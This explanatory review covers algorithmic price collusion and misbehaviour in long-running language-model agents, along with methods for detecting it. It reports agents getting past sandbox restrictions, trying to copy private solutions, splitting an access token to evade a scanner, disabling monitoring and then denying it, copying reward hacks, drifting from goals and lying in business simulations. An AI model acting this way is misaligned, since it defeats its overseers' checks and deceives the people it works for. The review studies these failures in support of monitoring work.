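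This kind of punishment deters a seller only if it gives enough weight to later profits. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 16 once, then 6 in each of two price-war rounds, then 10 again. It gains 6 now and loses 4γ + 4γ² later, so undercutting pays when γ is below about 0.82. In the experiment, lowering γ to 0.35 reduced the share of cartel profit from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the coarse choice of prices. The share rose slightly at even lower values, which the researchers attribute to γ's side effect on learning speed.

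In any single round, an observer would see only two prices. Even a long record might not reveal the threat of punishment, because sellers that never undercut each other never trigger it. Calvano and colleagues exposed it by intervening in the market, and they suggest that competition authorities could test suspect algorithms in a similar way.

The most common objection is that the sellers learned far too slowly for a real market. With typical settings, their behavior settled after about 850,000 rounds, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier and that companies could train their programs in simulation first. When they paired trained sellers with new partners, the share of cartel profit dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the original training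 took. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs.

Critics also question whether the high prices reflect collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices up, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. It discusses work by Abada and Lambin, who attribute seemingly collusive results to poor exploration. The forced price cuts are evidence of real punishment in Calvano and colleagues' market, but other designs may give different results. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites experiments in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude, and others in which collusion broke down when the policies moved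 from the training environment to the market.

The review also finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Automated pricing is widespread. Calvano and colleagues cite a finding by Chen, Mislove and Wilson that more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices in 2015. But pricing software can follow fixed rules instead of learning, and companies rarely disclose what they use.

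Language models weaken the objection about learning time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these models can follow plain-language instructions across many environments without the long training that earlier pricing agents often needed. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated firms run by language models kept a memory of past rounds and divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers and found that some kept prices above the competitive level.

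These results also come from simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that studies of algorithmic collusion typically use identical or nearly identical sellers in highly simplified markets. Real competitors may differ in their models, instructions and information, and in how much they value future profit. A single impatient seller could find it worthwhile to undercut its rivals even if they would punish it for doing so.

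## What has been seen in long-running language-model agents

The pricing agents in those experiments made one small decision per round. Developers now also give language models whole jobs that take hours or days. When a long run goes wrong, people often say the agent went off track, which can mean three different things.

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in one folder of a company's code. It may overreach by fixing the bug but also changing files it had no permission to touch. It may lose its goal by tidying the code in response to colleagues' repeated complaints about the mess and never returning to the bug. Or it may become incoherent, misreading an error message and then sending dozens of emails about an outage that never happened.

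The theory of proxy rewards mainly predicts overreach, because an agent that optimises hard for getting a bug fixed has no reason to respect limits that its score leaves out. Incoherent behaviour does not raise the score, so it needs another explanation.

### Working past the limits of the task

In July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when its staff began using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry.

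One incident came during a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Restrictions on its test environment should have prevented it from posting to GitHub, but after about an hour it found a way around them and published the result.

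Earlier models had failed to get past the restrictions and given up on that part of the job. They may have misread their instructions in the same way and done no harm only because they didn't persist. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation system. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model tried to get around it and told the user so. This is a clear attempt at reward hacking, since copying an answer defeats the purpose of the exercise. The GitHub case is less clear, because the model had done the work itself and had received conflicting instructions.

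OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reads whole trajectories. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. In replays of earlier situations, the safeguards still missed some behavior that OpenAI rated as minor. In one replay, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and tried to enter machines that belonged to other employees, without a good reason.

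In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest issue is heading for a serious failure later. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and so argues for starting with limited, monitored use.

The July incidents do not show that the model had any goal beyond finishing its task. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents*, published in March 2026, had reported no evidence of other motives in the company's agents, such as self-preservation. One reader objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, and that a scheming model might not report its own scheming.

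A wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents did interfere with monitoring. The agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safeguards, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it could not yet satisfactorily explain it.

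### How often agents cheat

Individual incidents don't show how often agents cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives rates from an unfinished benchmark, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in two of the test environments. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, at about 30%.

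Cheating rates depend on the choice of tasks and on what counts as cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or takes a prohibited action. It treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute found cheating attempts by every model in its cybersecurity tests. Misunderstanding the rules does not explain every case, since GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

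A low rate may also mean that a model recognises tests. peralice also gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 behaves better even when it only suspects a test, its measured rate will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

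User complaints are another source of evidence, though an imperfect one. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mainly from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong, and used a language model to sort them. The site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* puts 43.4% of the complaints under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions and 6.0% under reward hacking, with some in several categories. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 describe severe harm.

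These percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the runs that went well. They also depend on what people notice and choose to post. People will probably complain about an agent that deletes their files but may not notice one that games a test, so reward hacking could be more common than its 6% share suggests. The site describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

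### Cheating that spreads between agents

A single model's cheating rate can also change greatly depending on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round as one agent. Most of the agents (16,129) ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade treating test inputs specially and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by cheating. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted the code.

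| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the system | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents, no labels | 44% |

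The reviewer in the fifth row rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or that it may simply show them a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. But 68% is still far above the rate for agents working alone, so seeing a working method probably matters too.

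Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. With an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

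Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and in all 84 of those cases it reported the faulty test. This does not show which company's models resist copying better. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments also used only one kind of task, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

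Only the text the agent read changed. The model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen a rate of 7% and had no warning that it could reach 94%.

### Losing the original goal

Text that builds up during a run can also change an agent's goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift. They had four models manage a fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. No stock served both goals. The agents then received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct orders to switch to it.

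The drift score compares each run with one that has no such pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in the run without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that just stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly for every model.

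It is debatable how much of this is drift. A human fund manager would treat emails from stakeholders as evidence of what the fund is for, and a one-line goal leaves room for an agent to do the same. Clearer prompts had a large effect, which suggests that some agents were resolving an ambiguity rather than forgetting their goal.

A second set-up leaves less room for this reading. The agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal, cutting emissions, and then switch back to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the old, polluting stocks than at buying suitable new ones. Much of the drift therefore consisted of keeping old stocks, which a check on each purchase would not catch.

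Arike and colleagues then tested whether longer runs caused more drift because the agent was further from its original instructions. If so, meaningless filler should have the same effect as an equally long stretch of trading. They replaced the trading phase with one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. In another test, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. The more of these strings the agent had in its context, the worse it did afterwards. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

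Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models barely drifted over 30 steps under the original pressure. The researchers then let each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across the settings.

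Many models that failed had understood the goal. In one experiment, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. Models that took over after the switch put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission ones they had inherited. How well a model followed its original instructions in a direct test also did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B came third in that test but drifted in several settings.

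The finding matters for long jobs because one agent often continues another's work, and a full transcript may pass on a bad habit along with the useful history. In Vaid's experiments, passing on only written notes largely removed the effect of an earlier cheat. This suggests that a short handover could help, although it might leave out instructions the next agent needs.

Goal drift is also harder to detect during a run than a crash or a repeated command. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says this is because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. Researchers could measure drift in the trading simulation because they had sorted every stock in advance by the goal it served.

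### Falling into incoherence

An agent with a fixed, simple goal can still stop making sense. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. They had to find suppliers, order stock, refill the machine and set prices. Each step was easy, but a run typically used about 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human player, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model had runs that derailed, often because of a small mistake about a delivery. The agent assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early and got an error. The agents often treated this error as a crisis, where a person would have checked again later.

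In the worst Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent decided to close the business. When the daily fee was still charged, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, and it answered further prompts by insisting that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent began describing its commands in text instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

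These failures are not reward hacking, because the agents lost money by them. Nor does a full memory explain them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can read at once and from what a system can store between steps. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped an average of 24 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also performed worse when given larger windows.

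### Do longer runs make errors more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure incoherence more generally. They ran a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance as a share of the total error.

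Suppose a program has to pass two tests. One agent always passes the first and always fails the second. Another randomly passes each test in half of its runs. Both fail half the tests on average. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is zero. For the second, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25 per test, so its incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on science questions, software tasks and questions about safety. Task difficulty could explain part of this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though they succeeded about as often. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions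 was noisier.

They conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure only partly supports this. If an agent passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1−p and its variance is p(1−p), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. An agent that fails at random once in ten runs has an incoherence of 90%, and one that fails nine times in ten has 10%. More capable models can therefore score as more incoherent just because their remaining failures are rare. On the software tasks, the measure also counts an agent that passes the tests by cheating as error-free.

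The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones stay on task for much longer. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the vending test, in which a run covers a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 from the same $500 start. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, but only $35 for the older Grok 4.3. The best models kept up a steady rate of activity all year and showed no decline.

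Agents can now score low for reasons other than confusion. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a benchmark where models run a vending machine for a year, after suspecting throughout that it was being tested. The model remembered details from the paper on the benchmark, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts.

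As the agents became more coherent, overreach became easier to see. The prompt tells them that their bank balance at the end of the year is the only thing that counts. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in view or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the most, so dishonesty was not necessary for a high score.

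### When a flawed reward is known to be the cause

To show that a flawed reward caused a behavior, researchers must train a model on that reward and compare it with the same model without that training. Earlier studies did this with small models, using either simulated users' ratings or mathematics problems with a planted loophole. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a test closer to commercial practice.

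Researchers at Anthropic took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the company's own production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but its misbehavior also spread well beyond the tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

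In one variation, the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior did not follow. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so the harm depended partly on how the model interpreted its cheating. Vaid cites the study as one of several in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

The study shows that rewards from real training tasks can cause broad misbehavior, but not how often they do, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose the tasks.

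OpenAI's July account of its long-running model does not compare versions trained on different rewards, so the reward's role in the model's behavior can only be inferred. A reward for finishing tasks, with no penalty for ignoring limits, would explain why the model kept trying. But a more capable model might get past restrictions that stopped earlier models even if training had not made it more persistent. Teaching the model to remember instructions improved its behavior, which shows that training can reduce the problem but does not show that a flawed reward caused it.

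The experiments on copying and goal drift establish that text the agents read caused the behavior. Training may still affect how strongly such text influences a model, and Vaid suggests that training partly explains why Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In Vending-Bench 2, the flawed objective is in the prompt, which makes the bank balance the only measure of success. Running the same models with a prompt that also asked for honest dealing would show how much of the lying comes from that instruction and how much comes from the models themselves.

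## Estimating where a policy leads from its behaviour

The agents in Vending-Bench 2 had run for a full simulated year before anyone described their behaviour. Developers usually want to know where a policy will lead before it has run that long. Some methods search the network's internal computations for its goals or plans, while others need only its behaviour. The most direct behavioural method is to generate rollouts and count how many end badly.

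### What clean rollouts rule out

Suppose 300 runs show no failure. If the true failure rate were 1% per run, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no events does not prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

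Duration matters just as much for agents. If every step carries the same risk, a failure rate just under 1% for runs of 100 steps means a run of 10,000 steps will more likely than not include a failure. If failures become possible only after step 1,000, the short runs provide no information about them. The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. In Vaid's experiments, no number of solo runs would have revealed how often the model cheats after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

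Finding a rare failure can take more episodes than training the policy did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

The researchers made the search much faster by training a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. They trained it on records from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen more often. They then generated many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. For a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls, the median was 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Testers can also use a targeted search to estimate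 the ordinary failure rate by giving less weight to situations that the search tried more often than they would normally occur.

The shortcut works only if earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If the agent discovers a new exploit late in training, there are no earlier examples of that failure to learn from.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test can provide information about rare failures even if none occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would make a language model behave badly, for example by explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. These probabilities are often tiny but not zero. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and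 extended it to larger sets.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts elicits unwanted behaviour once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will elicit it once in 100 attempts and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 10. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

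Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider comparison, their method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but those prompts came from a random split of one set of 7,725 paraphrased prompts, so they were bound to resemble the rest. Both methods forecast responses to single prompts. In a long run, the agent's own actions determine what it encounters next, so testers cannot simply draw a sample of the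 situations it will face at step 1,000.

### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

Rollouts in the real world can be expensive or dangerous. Off-policy evaluation avoids them by estimating a new policy's results from another policy's logs. For example, the company behind the invented video app could use viewing data from its current recommender to predict watch time under a new one.

The standard technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old policy. At each step, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would take the logged action by the probability that the old policy would. The run's weight is the product of these ratios. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so one unusual run can outweigh thousands of others. *Breaking the Curse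 of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon".

The problem becomes serious sooner when the policies differ more. Suppose the old policy chooses between two videos at random, and the new one prefers the first. The table shows how many equally weighted runs would give as much information as a million logged runs.

| New policy picks the first video | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
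|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 905,000 | 370,000 | 48 |
| 60% of the time | 676,000 | 19,800 | Less than 1 |
| 80% of the time | 46,200 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Each figure is a million divided by the average squared weight. In the first row, the ratio at each step is either 1.1 or 0.9, so the average squared ratio is 1.01. Over 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

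Liu and colleagues avoid the product by weighting individual steps instead of whole runs. A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends on each state and action, so the correct weight for a logged step is

(new policy's share of time in the state ÷ old policy's share) × (ratio for the action taken)

This weight has the same two factors regardless of the run's length. In the video app, policy A leaves viewers stuck half the time and policy B about 9% of the time. To evaluate B from A's logs, an analyst would weight each step with a stuck viewer by about 0.18 and each step with a casual viewer by about 1.82. If stuck viewers watch for eight minutes and casual viewers for five, the weighted average is 5.3 minutes, the correct figure for B.

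The analyst does not know in advance what share of its time B spends in each state, so the method has to infer these shares. It uses the fact that, over the long run, the rate at which a policy enters a state must match the share of time it spends there. For any guess at the ratios, the analyst can calculate the implied entry rates from the logged transitions. Liu and colleagues adjust the guess to reduce the largest mismatch between these rates and the implied shares, which they find using a second function. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses a similar ratio to learn better policies from logs.

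To use the method, the analyst needs the probabilities with which both policies choose actions. The second function must be flexible enough to detect any mismatch that matters. Without discounting, the new policy must settle into a single long-run distribution. The log must also record the full state, but a real video app's log would not show which viewers were stuck.

For reward hacking, the most important requirement is that the old policy has visited every state the new one will visit. If no boat in the CoastRunners log had entered the lagoon where the targets reappear, reweighting the log could not have predicted what an agent would do there.

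### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Another approach is to compare a new policy's behaviour with that of a policy people have already checked. Pan and colleagues built a test for this, called Polynomaly, from policies in their traffic and epidemic simulations. A detector receives one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not optimal results, and must sort other policies into acceptable and problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

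The detectors run the unknown policy 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the epidemic. At regular intervals, they compare the probabilities it gives each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They then score the policy by either the average distance between the two over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

The results below are the probability that a random problematic policy scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

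| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
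| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The average distance did little better than guessing on the task where large networks learn to park a car on the ramp. A second formula for the average scored 45.2% on the epidemic task, which is worse than guessing. For each task, at least one detector scored above 70%, but a developer would need to know already which policies were bad in order to find out which detector to use.

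The samples are also small. The 81.0% in the first row means that the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. A more basic limitation is that distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm, since a policy that drives better than the trusted one also differs from it. A policy trained to satisfy such a detector could learn to evade it, so Pan and colleagues say that detectors need to keep working when policies are optimised against them.

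### When every step passes

Language-model agents leave logs that people and other models can read, so a monitor can judge each action directly. This can fail even if every judgment is reasonable. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines the failure as a run in which each action is safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence violates a safety rule. For example, someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send it to the team. The agent searches the customer database, saves what it finds to a file and emails the file through an outside service. Each step is part of the job, but the file contains customers' personal details.

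Another difficulty is that only a few steps in a long run may contain any sign of risk, and the consequences may appear many steps after the cause (Hong, Wang and colleagues, *TRACE*, 2026).

SafetyDrift is meant to forecast violations. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated office and technical tasks in 357 runs, and used 285 of the runs to count how often agents moved from each level to every other.

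Those frequencies can be used to forecast any number of steps ahead. An agent at the second level, "mild", has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%, and within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses separate frequencies for each type of task, because the same level carries a different risk in different tasks. In communication tasks, a mild level led to a violation within five steps 85% of the time. In system administration and debugging, the figure was below 5% from any level.

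On the 72 remaining runs, the monitor caught 95% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. The first four rows of the table come from those runs, and the last row is calculated from the violation counts for all 357 runs.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 45% | 56% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging one step at a time | 53% | 38% | 588 ms |
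| Language model that also gets the last three actions | 58% | 47% | 646 ms |
| SafetyDrift | 95% | 12% | Under 0.01 ms |
| Flag every communication and data-handling run | 97% | 12% | None |

The last row is a serious problem for the forecast. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 other runs. Someone who knew only the type of task could have done as well as SafetyDrift and given the warning before the first step. The experiment therefore does not show that tracking the agent's steps adds anything to knowing its task.

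The labelling rules count an outside email as a violation if the agent has already accessed sensitive data, even if the agent removed that data from the message. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. It may also make the language-model judges look less accurate than they were, since some of the emails they passed may have been harmless.

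### Finding the fault in a finished run

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can judge complete runs. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which any danger comes from the agent's own errors rather than from someone attacking or misleading it. The benchmark sorts these errors into five types: exceeding what the user authorised, relying on tools or permissions the agent lacks, misstating facts, skipping a required check, and losing track of what it has done. For example, an agent asked to compare hotels might book one, or an agent might report that an email was sent after the tool returned an error.

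The researchers generated safe synthetic runs, inserted one to three errors into copies of them, and kept only those that all three human reviewers accepted. The final set has 400 risky and 136 safe synthetic runs, plus 60 that they reconstructed from patterns in a company's safety audits.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the tested models at deciding whether a run was unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 80 out of 100, compared with 91 for trained people. When models also had to find each risky step to within three steps and identify its exact type from a list of twelve, none scored above 38, while people scored 73. A model can therefore often detect that a run went wrong without identifying where or how, which makes its warnings harder for a person to check.

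Wang and colleagues also cut the risky runs off right after the first risky action, to approximate the information available to a monitor during a run. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 88% of the risky runs when they were complete but only 40% when they were cut short. It also raised fewer false alarms on partial runs, flagging 7% of the safe ones compared with about 24% of safe complete runs. Much of the evidence in a finished run apparently comes from what happens after the first risky action, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

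### OpenAI's monitor and its replay test

In one incident, OpenAI's long-running model split an access token into two pieces and rejoined them only when its program ran, so a scanner that looked for the whole token found nothing. After this and other incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the trajectory during a run for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

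OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" than before, but it did not publish the number of situations, the share of bad actions caught or the rate of false alarms. OpenAI rated some of the misses as minor, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop but timed out before taking effect.

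A replay only approximates the original run, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct each environment. OpenAI also tested the safeguards on failures it already knew about when it designed them, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The test does not measure how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI described the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a real problem.

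### Step-level and run-level checks

Checking each action before it takes effect can prevent harm that a check on the finished run could only report. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes guard models for both kinds of check. The step-level models judge each proposed action but still use the entire history up to that point. On three benchmarks, the best step-level model, which has 4 billion parameters, correctly classified at least 88% of safe actions and at least 88% of unsafe ones.

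Judging whether a whole run is safe becomes harder as runs get longer. GPT-6.1 Sol judged about 95% of runs correctly on a benchmark averaging about two tool calls per run, but only 63% on one averaging 49. Accuracy alone does not show how a model trades off missed failures against false alarms. The published scores for the longer runs imply that GPT-6.1 Sol caught about 98% of unsafe runs but also flagged about 61% of safe ones. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, caught about 62% of unsafe runs but flagged 3% of safe ones.

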